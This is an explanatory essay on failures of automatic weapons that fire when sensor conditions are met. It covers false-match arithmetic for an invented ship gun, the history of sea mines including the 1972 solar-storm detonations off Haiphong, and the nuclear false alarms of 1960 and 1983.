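# Failures of automatic weapons that fire when sensor conditions are met

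## How a weapon decides to fire from sensor readings, and how the decision goes wrong

Some weapons fire without a further human decision once their sensors detect conditions that people set in advance. A magnetic mine explodes when a steel hull disturbs the surrounding magnetic field. A ship's defensive gun can open fire because an object is fast, close and heading for the ship. People may switch the weapon on seconds or months before it fires, and after that, the sensor readings determine what it hits. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when or where, and the weapon need not use artificial intelligence.

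Lawyers and diplomats call these devices autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs them, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A person activates a weapon by putting it into a state in which it may fire by itself. Campaigners for a ban use nearly the same definition. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

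Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the machinery is. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and observe that it takes in purely mechanical devices, missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. They consider it too broad to be useful in debate. For the study of accidents the breadth is a help, because a mine with a simple trigger and a gun with a computer can go wrong in some of the same ways. (The American directive leaves mines out of its scope, although its definition would seem to fit them.)

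A United Nations expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a human operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of the target beforehand. Lundgren and Wood quote the wording that the group agreed in 2026, which refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that this hardly narrows the definition, since debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people.

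### From activation to firing

This example uses an invented gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

An officer activates the gun and chooses a mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system finds and recommends targets, but a person must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the gun fires whenever its conditions are met, unless someone stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) calls the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". The human is "out of the loop" if nobody can supervise the machine and stop it while it works.

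Some time after the officer chooses automatic mode, the radar registers an echo 12 kilometres away. A single echo could come from a missile, a bird or the crest of a wave, so the computer waits for more and joins those that fit one moving object into a track. From the track it estimates the object's speed and course and how near to the ship it will pass. Each new echo improves the estimates, and the gun's designers require ten seconds of echoes. The object is closing at 300 metres per second, so after ten seconds it is 9 kilometres away.

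The computer then compares the track with the target profile, the measurable features used to identify the intended target. Radar measures motion and echo strength, not hostility, so the designers had to choose a combination of measurements that missiles usually show and other objects usually do not. For this gun, the profile is a closing speed of at least 200 metres per second and a predicted path that passes within 500 metres of the ship.

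The invented gun next uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly craft answer with a code of their own. It also accepts the reply of a civil airliner's transponder. A valid reply is good evidence that the object is harmless. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly pilot may have a broken transponder or an out-of-date code, and a neutral aircraft may carry no suitable equipment. IFF therefore cannot identify an enemy, and a rule that counts a missing reply towards a decision to fire can contribute to an attack on a friendly or neutral aircraft.

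Fifteen seconds after the first echo, the object is 7.5 kilometres away and comes within the range where the designers allow an engagement. All the conditions for firing are now met, and an alarm sounds. Five seconds later, with the object at 6 kilometres, the gun fires. Those five seconds are the veto window, the time between the system's decision to fire and the last moment a person can stop it. In that time, the operator has to hear the alarm, find the track on the display, assess it and press a button.

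Scharre attributes the delay before a person corrects the system partly to communications and partly to the time the person needs to realise that it is misbehaving. He compares the operator to a driver who is free to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic but who, particularly when inattentive, has "merely the illusion of control". The gun's designers could allow more time for correction by making the gun decide earlier or fire later. However, an earlier decision would rest on fewer echoes, and a later shot would leave less time to destroy a real missile, which at 300 metres per second is only 20 seconds from the ship when the gun opens fire.

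### Thresholds and false matches

Written out, the gun's rule is a conjunction, a statement that is true only if every one of its parts is true:

In automatic mode, the weapon fires at an object if it has tracked the object for at least 10 seconds, the object is no more than 7.5 km away and closing at 200 m/s or faster, its predicted passing distance is 500 m or less, and it has sent no valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. An operator has 5 seconds to veto the decision to fire.

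The conditions joined by AND are the engagement criteria. A false match occurs when something other than the intended target satisfies them.

A rule that requires several conditions at once screens out harmless objects quickly because each condition removes most of what the others let through. Suppose that, of the harmless tracks the gun has held for ten seconds inside its range, one in 20 is fast enough, one in 50 of the fast ones will pass close enough, and one in 50 of those returns no valid IFF reply. Then only one in 50,000 satisfies the whole rule (1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50). Real missiles can fail the same conditions, though far less often. If 99% are fast enough, the computer correctly predicts the path of 98% of those, and for 98% of the remainder the receiver does not mistake stray noise for a valid reply, then about 95% of missiles satisfy the rule and the gun lets the rest through.

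Loosening a threshold adds to the readings that count as a match without removing any. The share of real attacks that match can therefore only rise or stay level, and so can the share of harmless tracks. Tightening the threshold can only lower both shares or leave them level. Since slow missiles and fast aircraft overlap in speed, no cut-off on speed alone can fully separate them, and whoever sets the cut-off is choosing whether to miss more missiles or fire on more aircraft.

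The table shows three hypothetical settings for the gun. Each covers 1,000 days with ten real attacks, 300,000 harmless tracks and no operator to veto a decision to fire.

| Setting | Attacks that match | Harmless tracks that match | Attacks missed | Wrongful firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 95% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Loose | 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 60 |

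Going from the middle setting to the loose one prevents an average of 0.4 missed attacks but adds 54 wrongful firings. The change is clearly not worth making in quiet waters, but it might be sensible in a week when missiles arrive every day and civil traffic has fled. The American directive allows for this trade-off. The Department of Defense asks for the risk of unintended engagements to be reduced to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a commander could reach by never engaging anything. To reduce both missed attacks and false matches, engineers need better measurements or a further feature that separates missiles from aircraft, such as heat, because moving the existing thresholds reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

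### Four causes of unintended engagement, and one that is different

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense lists causes of failure ranging from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This list mixes errors that call for different remedies, so it is useful to separate four causes according to what was true when the weapon fired.

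A weapon can fire at the wrong object even when its sensors and software work correctly. For example, a friendly jet with a dead transponder might dive towards a ship at 220 metres per second. The radar measures its speed accurately, the predicted path is right, and there is no IFF reply. The jet fits the target profile because the profile describes readings expected from an enemy missile, and other objects can produce the same readings. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a short white paper about machine learning, describes a hypothetical system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and attacks construction sites and firework displays. The paper presents this as a learning system exploiting its goal, but a fixed rule with "loud bang" as its target profile would make the same mistake.

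A neural network trained to recognise targets may mistake another object for a target because of a resemblance that no person would notice. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers labelled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are now old, but they illustrate how hard it is for an operator to guess in advance which harmless things a network will mistake for targets.

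In a false reading, the measurements themselves are wrong. For example, the computer may join echoes from several wave crests into one fast track where no object exists, or interference may garble a friendly jet's reply so that the receiver records none. An enemy can also cause false readings by feeding the sensors invented signals (spoofing). A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as heat detection, would probably expose the phantom track, because wave crests do not give off a missile's heat. It would help much less with the friendly jet, which is a real object and does give off heat.

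Sometimes the readings are accurate and the rule was reasonable when people wrote it, but the rule does not suit the present surroundings. Suppose the ship moves from the open ocean to waters beneath the approach to an airfield, where one in five fast aircraft passes within 500 metres of it instead of one in 50. The rate of false matches rises from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000, although no threshold has changed and no part has broken. Each wrongful firing there would also involve a correct reading of the wrong object, so the two causes overlap. The distinction is still useful because the crew can fix an unsuitable rule by changing the settings or the mode on the day the ship changes station, whereas a jet with a dead transponder can appear anywhere.

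A weapon's surroundings can change even when it stays in place. Colijn and Podar give the example of a long war in which uniforms and terrain gradually stop matching the data used to train a system. The political situation can also change. Scharre considers an armed drone that patrols during a crisis and attacks a legitimate enemy target when its operators do not want to start shooting. He calls this weakness brittleness, a machine's inability to depart from its instructions when they no longer fit the circumstances. Testing catches only some of these problems. Scharre cites a retired general's television remarks about eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the date line's location was well known.

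The remaining cause is a weapon left in the wrong mode. For example, a tired crew may forget to return the gun to semi-automatic after an exercise. Everyone on board believes the gun still needs human approval to fire, so when a friendly aircraft matches the profile the next morning and the alarm sounds, the operator waits for a permission request. The gun, still in automatic mode, fires without one. This can happen even when the rule suits the surroundings and the sensors work well.

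A component fault that bypasses the rule is a separate kind of failure. If damp short-circuits the firing circuit, the gun fires with no track on the screen and no criteria met. Stricter thresholds would make no difference, but an interlock helps. This is a physical or software barrier that prevents firing until a separate condition holds, such as someone turning a key. If the gun keeps a log, investigators can usually tell a short circuit from the four cases above, because only those cases leave a logged track that satisfied the rule.

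Coding errors are hard to place on either side of this boundary. If a programmer types 20 metres per second instead of 200, the computer correctly applies a rule that nobody approved. It seems best to count this as a fault that bypasses the approved rule, though an investigator could reasonably disagree. Scharre reports an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors.

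### A month of false matches

At the middle setting, the gun falsely matches one in 50,000 harmless tracks. If 300 harmless tracks come within its range each day and nobody intervenes, the expected number of wrongful firings is 300 ÷ 50,000, or 0.006 a day, which is about one every 167 days. Over 30 days the gun processes 9,000 harmless tracks. The chance that none of them matches is (1 − 1/50,000)^9,000, or 83.5%, so the chance of at least one wrongful firing is 16.5%.

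An operator who stops nine false matches in ten cuts that monthly chance to 1.8%. Whether real operators do so well depends on whether they have information the computer lacks. An operator who has heard over the radio that a helicopter is due back from patrol has independent information, but one who has only the gun's own display is looking at the same bad data as the computer. If that second operator stops one false match in five, the monthly chance is 13.4%, close to what it would be with no operator. Trusting automation too much, which was a factor in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, can have a similar effect even when better information is available.

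The share of the gun's firings that are correct depends on how often real attacks occur. Suppose there is one attack every 100 days and the gun detects 95% of attacks. It then fires correctly 0.0095 times a day and wrongly 0.006 times, so about 39% of its unsupervised firings are wrong. The share is this high, even though the gun fires on only one in 50,000 harmless tracks, because it meets 30,000 harmless tracks for every attack. If attacks become ten times rarer, the share rises to 86% with no change in the gun. The alert operator reduces the 39% to about 6%, provided that he or she never stops a justified shot.

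The calculation relies on independence assumptions that would not fully hold on a real ship. It gives each harmless track the same small chance of matching, regardless of what happened to the track before it. It assumes that traffic is steady from day to day and that attacks occur independently of it. It also assumes that the operator's chance of stopping a false match does not depend on whether the previous one was stopped.

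False matches probably come in bursts, since whatever caused one (a faulty receiver or a formation of friendly jets) is likely to be there a minute later. Suppose they come in groups of six. The expected number of wrongful firings in the month is still 0.18, but the chance of having any falls to about 3%, and a ship that has one has six. Scharre warns of this kind of event, in which an autonomous weapon may keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. He adds that identical weapons share identical flaws, so a whole fleet can fail together, whereas thousands of people rarely make the same mistake. For a navy with 20 such guns, multiplying one gun's expected number of wrongful firings by 20 gives the right average but may badly understate how many could happen on the worst day.

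The number of harmless objects that a weapon encounters matters as much as its rate of false matches. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a munition that circles in search of a target, can stay up for more than two and a half hours over a wide area. Even with the same seeker and targeting software, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong radar, though it can strike only one. A gun in automatic mode is exposed to possible targets for a long time and can fire repeatedly, so its crew's attention is especially important.

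### When the crew is asleep

The gun's firing rule doesn't depend on the crew, so its thresholds and rate of false matches stay the same if everyone on board falls asleep. But nobody is awake to veto a firing, so the gun fires five seconds after the alarm sounds. In the example, this raises the monthly chance of a wrongful firing from 1.8% to 16.5%. For a crew that had only the gun's own bad data to go on, the chance rises from 13.4% to 16.5%. This increase is smaller because that crew prevented fewer wrongful firings when awake.

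A crew that is awake can also notice that conditions have changed, a benefit the veto figures leave out. If the ship's IFF transmitter fails at midnight, for example, the gun sends no queries, receives no replies, and treats every aircraft as silent. Every aircraft then meets the last of the three screening conditions, so the rate of false matches rises from one in 50,000 to one in 1,000. Suppose a crew that is awake sees familiar aircraft turn into unknowns on the display and switches the gun to semi-automatic mode within half an hour. About six harmless tracks will have come within range by then, and the chance of a false match among them is 0.6%. If the crew sleeps for eight hours, the gun handles 100 tracks and the chance is 9.5%. If nobody checks the display for a month, the expected number of wrongful firings is nine.

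The definitions differ on how to classify the gun when all its operators are asleep. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, so the gun qualifies whether or not anyone is awake. Scharre's definition depends on whether a human is able to supervise the machine and intervene, so the gun becomes fully autonomous when the last operator falls asleep, even if no one has touched a switch.

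The extreme case is a ship whose whole crew is asleep while a gun is in automatic mode. The public record contains no verified instance of a weapon firing on a sensor match in those circumstances, but crews that are absent, overloaded or too slow for the veto window come close to it in varying degrees. Switching the gun to semi-automatic mode before the crew sleeps removes the risk that a false match will fire it, but also removes the defence, because nobody is awake to act on the gun's recommendations. A commander without enough people to keep a watch therefore has to choose between leaving the ship undefended and risking a wrongful firing. At 0.01 attacks a day, the chance of at least one attack in 30 days is about 26%, compared with a 16.5% chance of a wrongful firing if the gun stays in automatic mode.

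## Sea mines and the solar storm that set them off, 1907–1972

People choose a sea mine's trigger, lay the mine and leave. After that, nobody is there to veto a firing, whether the mine lasts a week or a year. The history of mines therefore shows how well fixed engagement criteria work without supervision. Hartmann (1975) writes in *Mine Warfare History and Technology* that a mine must, among other things, "withstand the false urges of its environment". He had been technical director of the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, which developed American mines, and much of his history concerns attempts to meet that requirement.

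### Contact mines and the Hague rules

The simplest mine fires when something touches it. At the end of 1777 the American inventor David Bushnell set kegs of gunpowder adrift on the Delaware River to attack British ships at Philadelphia. These were the first naval mines in Hartmann's history. A light shock would release the hammer of a gun lock inside each keg. The kegs missed the ships, which the British had moved close to shore because of ice, but one blew up a boat whose occupants had handled it, the first case in the history of a mine set off by something other than its target.

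In the 1840s Samuel Colt tested moored mines connected by electric cable to the shore, where an operator fired them with a battery. In one trial he destroyed an old schooner from a station five miles away. Because a person decides when to fire, such a mine fires at a ferry only if the operator mistakes the ferry for a warship. But it needs a cable and a lookout, so it is of little use far from a friendly coast.

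The standard trigger for automatic mines became the Hertz horn, a soft metal horn on the mine's case with a glass tube of liquid inside. When a hull bends the horn, the glass breaks and the liquid completes an electric circuit that fires the mine. The horn detects only that something has struck it hard. In February 1904 the Russian minelayer *Yenisei* sank off Port Arthur on a mine that its crew had just laid. Mines also fail to fire when they should. During the American attack on Mobile in 1864, a mine sank the leading ironclad, but the ships behind it steamed on safely because corrosion and wave action had ruined the other mines.

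A drifting mine can still fire after it leaves the battle and enters a shipping lane. Governments tried to limit this danger in Hague Convention VIII of 1907. Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also forbids anchored automatic contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. These terms are from the American text published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

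The one-hour limit covers only drifting mines, and the hour starts when control of the mine ends, which may be some time after it is laid. An anchored mine must become harmless when its mooring breaks, but Article 1 sets no time limit for one that stays in place, even if nobody is watching it. According to Hartmann, the United States and Britain had objected to automatic drifting mines and accepted them only with the one-hour condition.

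Delegates signed the Convention on 18 October 1907, and it entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's treaty record, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The law article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* argues that the treaty strictly covers only automatic contact mines, which effectively leaves out modern mines that fire without being touched. It also argues that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It still concludes that the Convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

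In 1918, in the largest early test of automatic mines, the US Navy planted 56,611 of them between Scotland and Norway against German submarines. Each had a long copper wire attached. When a steel hull touched the wire in salt water, the two metals generated a small current that fired the mine, so a submarine no longer had to strike the case. Hartmann estimates that a submarine crossing one row of mines had a 1 in 24 chance of touching a wire. Across 14 rows, its chance of setting off a mine was 45% (1 − (23/24)^14). The calculation uses no fact about the submarine except its width, so a neutral submarine at the same depth would have run the same risk.

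The Navy had done almost no performance tests on these mines before committing to them. About 4 to 8% fired soon after they were laid, which would be roughly 2,300 to 4,500 explosions, although component faults rather than false matches may have caused many of these. One explosion could also set off neighbouring mines (countermining), and the minelayers seem to have widened the spacing from 150 feet to between 250 and 300 feet because of this. The field sank six submarines. Clearing it took until September 1919, and Hartmann judged the work more dangerous than laying the mines.

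### From touch to magnetism, sound and pressure

An influence mine fires when it detects a ship's effect on its surroundings. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving ship changes the water pressure beneath it. The mine can lie on the seabed without an anchor, so it can carry more explosive, and aircraft can drop it into a harbour.

In November 1939 the British found a German magnetic mine that had landed by mistake on mudflats in the Thames estuary, and they took it apart. After the mine came to rest, clockwork adjusted a set of springs until a magnetic needle balanced against the local magnetic field. A ship passing overhead upset the balance and fired the mine. The adjustment kept the mine from firing because of differences in the field between locations, but it could not correct for natural changes in the field after the mine had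 settled.

American engineers later replaced the needle with a coil of wire around a magnetic rod. A changing magnetic field generates a voltage in a coil according to V = −N × dΦ/dt, where N is the number of turns and dΦ/dt is the rate at which the magnetic flux through the coil changes. A steady field generates no voltage, however strong, so the mine did not have to be adjusted for its location. But turning the coil in the Earth's field generates a voltage just as a passing ship does, so navies could not moor such a mine, because its swaying would have fired it.

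Engineers solved that problem by mounting three coils at right angles and adding the squares of their outputs. The sum is the square of the total field (B² = Bx² + By² + Bz²), which stays the same whichever way the mine turns. This prevented false matches caused by the mine turning, without having to make it less sensitive to ships.

The other side could still manipulate the readings. Degaussing, which cancels a ship's magnetism with electric coils, kept real ships from matching the target profile. The United States fitted nearly 13,000 ships with the equipment during the Second World War, at a cost of about $300 million. British tugs instead produced a false target. They towed long cables and passed a current through the sea between them, which created a magnetic field like that of a large ship and set off mines in empty water behind the tugs. The tugs had to cross the mines first, so their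 crews depended on degaussing to survive. Pressure readings were harder to manipulate, but ordinary waves could set off the sensors.

### Delays, counters, combined sensors and sterilisers

By 1945 American mines contained several devices that restricted when they could fire. One was an arming delay, which prevents a mine from firing for a set period after it enters the water. The loss of the *Yenisei* shows why minelayers wanted one. A delay can also give other ships time to leave. A 1969 plan by the US Chief of Naval Operations for mining Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, specified 72 hours so that ships from third countries could get out (the plan is held by the National Security Archive). An arming delay is a simple forerunner of the arming rules in modern munitions, but it depends only on time. Once the period ends, the mine will fire at a merchant ship delayed by a broken engine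 as readily as at a warship.

Ship counters were added to mines to make them harder to sweep. A mine with its counter set to five does not fire until the fifth matching signal, so a sweeper can pass over it four times without setting it off, and the crew may wrongly report the channel clear. The counter affects which ship the mine hits but does not identify that ship. If one passing ship in ten is an enemy warship and the order of traffic is random, the fifth ship still has a 90% chance of being something else. A counter gives some protection against a single natural disturbance, which would use up only one count, but a solar storm with repeated fluctuations could use up all five and set off the mine.

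Combining sensors was a more direct way to reduce false matches. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory joined a pressure sensor to a magnetic one so that the mine fired only if both detected a ship at the same time. As with the invented gun's rule, each condition screens out most of what the other lets through, since waves that satisfy the pressure condition seldom coincide with a magnetic disturbance. The combination also made the mine, in Hartmann's words, "virtually unsweepable", because a sweeper would have had to imitate both effects at once. American commanders held it back until late in the war for fear that the enemy would copy it, but the Germans had a similar mine and used it against the Allied invasion of Europe in 1944. Such a mine can still fire on a neutral freighter, which produces both readings, and may miss a warship that is degaussed well enough not to trigger the magnetic sensor.

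A steriliser uses a clock or a slow electrochemical process to disable a mine after a set time. This limits how long a forgotten mine on the seabed can endanger shipping, roughly as the Hague Convention required for drifting mines. The steriliser does not change what sets the mine off before then, and it can fail. A passing captain also cannot tell whether a mine is still live. *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor* (Greer, 1997), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that most of the American mines at Haiphong had become harmless on schedule by the time the US Navy came to clear them in 1973. The North Vietnamese did not know this, and the United States used the pace of the largely unnecessary clearance to put pressure on them over the release of prisoners.

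These devices limited when a mine could fire and which sensor readings would fire it, but none let it identify who was on board the ship. According to Hartmann, designers also had to choose how sensitive to make the sensors. A mine that was too sensitive would explode before a ship was close enough to suffer serious damage, and one that was not sensitive enough would let some ships pass within damaging range.

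### The explosions of 4 August 1972

President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports in May 1972 to cut off supplies and press its government to negotiate. About 80% of the country's supplies came by sea through Haiphong. Aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* laid the first mines, which armed themselves three days later. No ship tried to cross the field. Greer reports that the mines lasted less than six months, so the Navy had to replace them several times and eventually laid over 11,000 in the waters near Haiphong.

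The planners of 1969 had argued that any damage would be "self inflicted", since a ship could be damaged only if it chose to enter waters that the United States had openly declared unsafe. Greer is uneasy with this reasoning. He compares it to that of a terrorist who holds a bomb on an aircraft and claims that nobody will be hurt if everyone meets his terms, though Greer adds that the comparison fails because the terrorist has no just cause. The planners also assumed that a mine would explode only when a ship came near it.

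On 4 August 1972 the crew of an American naval aircraft near a minefield off Hon La, south of Haiphong, saw 20 to 25 explosions in about 30 seconds. They also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water, which may have marked earlier explosions. No ship was there to account for the explosions. The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* gives these details in its account of research that Delores Knipp and colleagues published in *Space Weather* in 2018. The mines were Destructors, which American aircraft dropped into coastal waters, and many of them had triggers that responded to changes in the magnetic field.

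The Navy began investigating at once. Investigators ruled out the Destructors' self-destruct timers because the shortest setting still had 30 days to run. On 15 August Admiral Bernard Clarey, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked about the hypothesis that solar activity was responsible. Scientists knew that the Sun could disturb the Earth's magnetic field, but it was unclear whether the disturbance could be strong enough to fire a mine. Investigators visited the government's Space Environment Laboratory near Boulder, Colorado, and eventually found "a high degree of probability" that the August storm had detonated the Destructors.

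That finding stayed out of scientific discussion for decades. The U.S. Navy's *The Mining of North Vietnam, 8 May 1972 to 14 January 1973* (1975), a 143-page report from its Mine Warfare Project Office, is now in a university archive. Knipp began looking for such a document after a colleague remembered uniformed naval officers and a few people in dark suits visiting his boss. *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018), an article from her university, the University of Colorado Boulder, reports that she found a naval report declassified around 1990 and was surprised that it already linked the explosions to the Sun. She and her co-authors then tracked down scientific reports of the storm from the United States, Japan and Europe.

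Observatories had recorded four solar flares between 2 and 4 August. The largest probably came with a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas thrown out by the Sun. Such clouds usually take two or three days to reach the Earth, but this one arrived in 14.6 hours, probably because earlier ejections had cleared its path. When it hit the Earth's magnetic field, it drove electric currents high above the ground, and these currents changed the field at the surface.

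That change can produce the same reading in a magnetic mine as a ship does. Suppose a mine fires if the field changes by more than 50 nanotesla (nT), a unit of magnetic field strength, within ten seconds. A ship that changes the field by 200 nT in ten seconds would set it off, but a solar storm that causes the same change evenly over an hour would not, because the field would change by less than 1 nT in any ten seconds. If the storm suddenly changed the field by 60 nT, the mine would fire. The sensor would have measured the field correctly, but the assumption that only a nearby ship would change it so fast would be wrong.

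The importance of sudden changes may explain why the August 1972 storm looks modest on the Dst index, a common measure of magnetic storms in which larger negative numbers mean stronger storms. It reached only −125 nT, compared with −383 nT for a storm in 2003. The index consists of hourly values, so it can miss a jump that lasts seconds. The evidence for a large enough jump at Hon La remains indirect. In *Powerful solar storm likely detonated mines during Vietnam War*, Griffin (2018) reports Knipp's view that the disturbances were "likely" strong enough to meet the mines' firing requirements. *August 4, 1972 revisited*, a study of a cable failure in the American Midwest on the same day, found that the disturbance there was too localised to fit the older explanation of the failure. Measurements from one region are therefore an uncertain guide to what happened in another.

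It is also unclear which solar disturbance set off the mines. The fast cloud left the Sun with a flare at 06:21 Universal Time on 4 August and reached Earth at about 21:00. In North Vietnam that was about four in the morning on 5 August, too dark to see patches of mud. If the recorded date of the explosions is in Universal Time, the crew could have seen the patches soon after dawn. If it is in local time, the mines exploded before the fast cloud arrived, and a disturbance from one of the earlier flares would be a more likely cause. Both possibilities are consistent with the Navy's finding that the solar storm caused the explosions.

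A disturbance that reached the whole minefield at once accounts for both the first explosion and the clustering of the rest. Chance failures are a poor alternative. If 25 mines had failed independently over three months, one would have gone off about every three or four days, and a cluster of more than 20 within half a minute would be extraordinarily unlikely. Countermining, in which one explosion sets off other mines, could explain some of the later explosions but not the first. Scharre describes the danger of identical weapons that share a flaw, and in this case it means that adding more mines of the same type would have produced more false triggers.

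The number of mines that exploded is much less certain. The explosions and mud patches at Hon La add up to between 45 and 55 if none overlap. Griffin, citing Knipp, writes that the Navy attributed more than 4,000 detonations to the storm. That would equal more than a third of all the mines laid near Haiphong during the campaign. The aircraft's crew watched one area for a short time, so many other mines could have exploded unseen. More cautiously, CU Boulder puts the number at "dozens, and maybe more", and Greer writes only of a large number.

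The Navy replaced the lost mines, which is the only documented change. Neither Greer nor Griffin mentions a change to the firing mechanism. The Navy had long had a plausible remedy, since the combined mines it used against Japan in 1945 needed a pressure reading as well as a magnetic one, and a solar storm does not change the water pressure on the seabed. No account mentions a ship or a person hit by the explosions. The explosions were false matches without an unintended engagement, and they harmed the United States by weakening its blockade until aircraft could lay more mines.

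### CAPTOR and the move from exploding to launching

By 1975, according to Hartmann, mines could process information from many sensors and decide to fire, wait or reject. The mines described so far all exploded where they lay, but the American CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", held a homing torpedo in a capsule. The Navy moored the capsule in deep water, where an explosion on the seabed would be too far from a submarine to damage it. When the capsule's sensors detected a submarine sound that matched the target profile, the capsule released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine and steered towards it. CAPTOR entered service in 1979.

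The advantage of launching a torpedo was its longer reach. If an ordinary mine can damage a vessel 50 metres away and a launched torpedo can hit one 5 kilometres away (both figures invented), the torpedo covers 10,000 times the area, since area grows with the square of distance. A navy can then close a stretch of ocean with far fewer weapons. But more harmless vessels also come within range of each weapon, which creates more chances for a false match.

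A mine that launches a homing torpedo can also hit something other than what triggered it. A contact mine explodes beside the vessel that touched it, but a torpedo has to find the target again with its own sensors after it leaves the capsule. When a natural disturbance sets off an ordinary mine in empty water, as at Hon La, it wastes the mine. If a false match releases a torpedo, the torpedo starts searching and could hit a vessel that played no part in triggering it.

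## Nuclear warning errors and the Soviet Perimeter system, 1960–1985

The mines off Hon La exploded because nobody could check the sensor reading before it set off the charge. Natural events have also set off false alarms in the radars and satellites that watch for nuclear attack, but these systems send their alarms to people. Officers judged such alarms to be false in 1960 and 1983. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system meant to keep retaliation possible after an attack had killed the leaders who would normally order it.

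### The moon over Thule, 1960

The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first station, near Thule in Greenland, sent out two fans of radar pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer used the echoes to estimate an object's path and where it would land. According to Ray's declassified official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force wanted a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere.

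On 5 October 1960, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into the lower radar fan. The display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The moon reached the upper fan 20 minutes later.

The false alarm probably occurred because the radar system misjudged the moon's distance. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo takes 0.03 seconds to return from Thule's maximum range of about 4,600 kilometres, but about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the old echo to a recent pulse and place the moon within missile range. The eventual remedy fits this explanation. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues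 for the Defense Department, mentions improved "gating", which filters out unwanted echoes.

In both histories, the reason for doubting the alarm is that the computer predicted no points of impact. The timing was also odd, because planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes, and it was unlikely to spend 20 of them climbing from one fan to the other. Thule did not yet have the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, because construction began only that month.

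Popular accounts add two dramatic details that appear in neither of the two official histories. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a senior NORAD officer named Slemon calls off the alert after learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is in New York, which would have been a sensible reason to doubt the warning.

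Later false alarms showed that requiring a detection in both fans screened out electrical noise but not real objects in the sky. At Thule, electrical interference from passing vehicles and test equipment produced signals in only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not take them seriously. Orbiting satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, as the moon had, at Thule and at a second station in Alaska.

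### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites watched American missile fields at a slant so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The angle was also supposed to prevent false alarms, because sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of air to reach the sensor. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up, which maximised the reflection from high clouds. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before.

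The computer reported one missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the alarm to "missile attack". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what followed. The crew at the satellite command centre checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators viewing the satellite's picture saw no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told the next command post that he considered the alarm false. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

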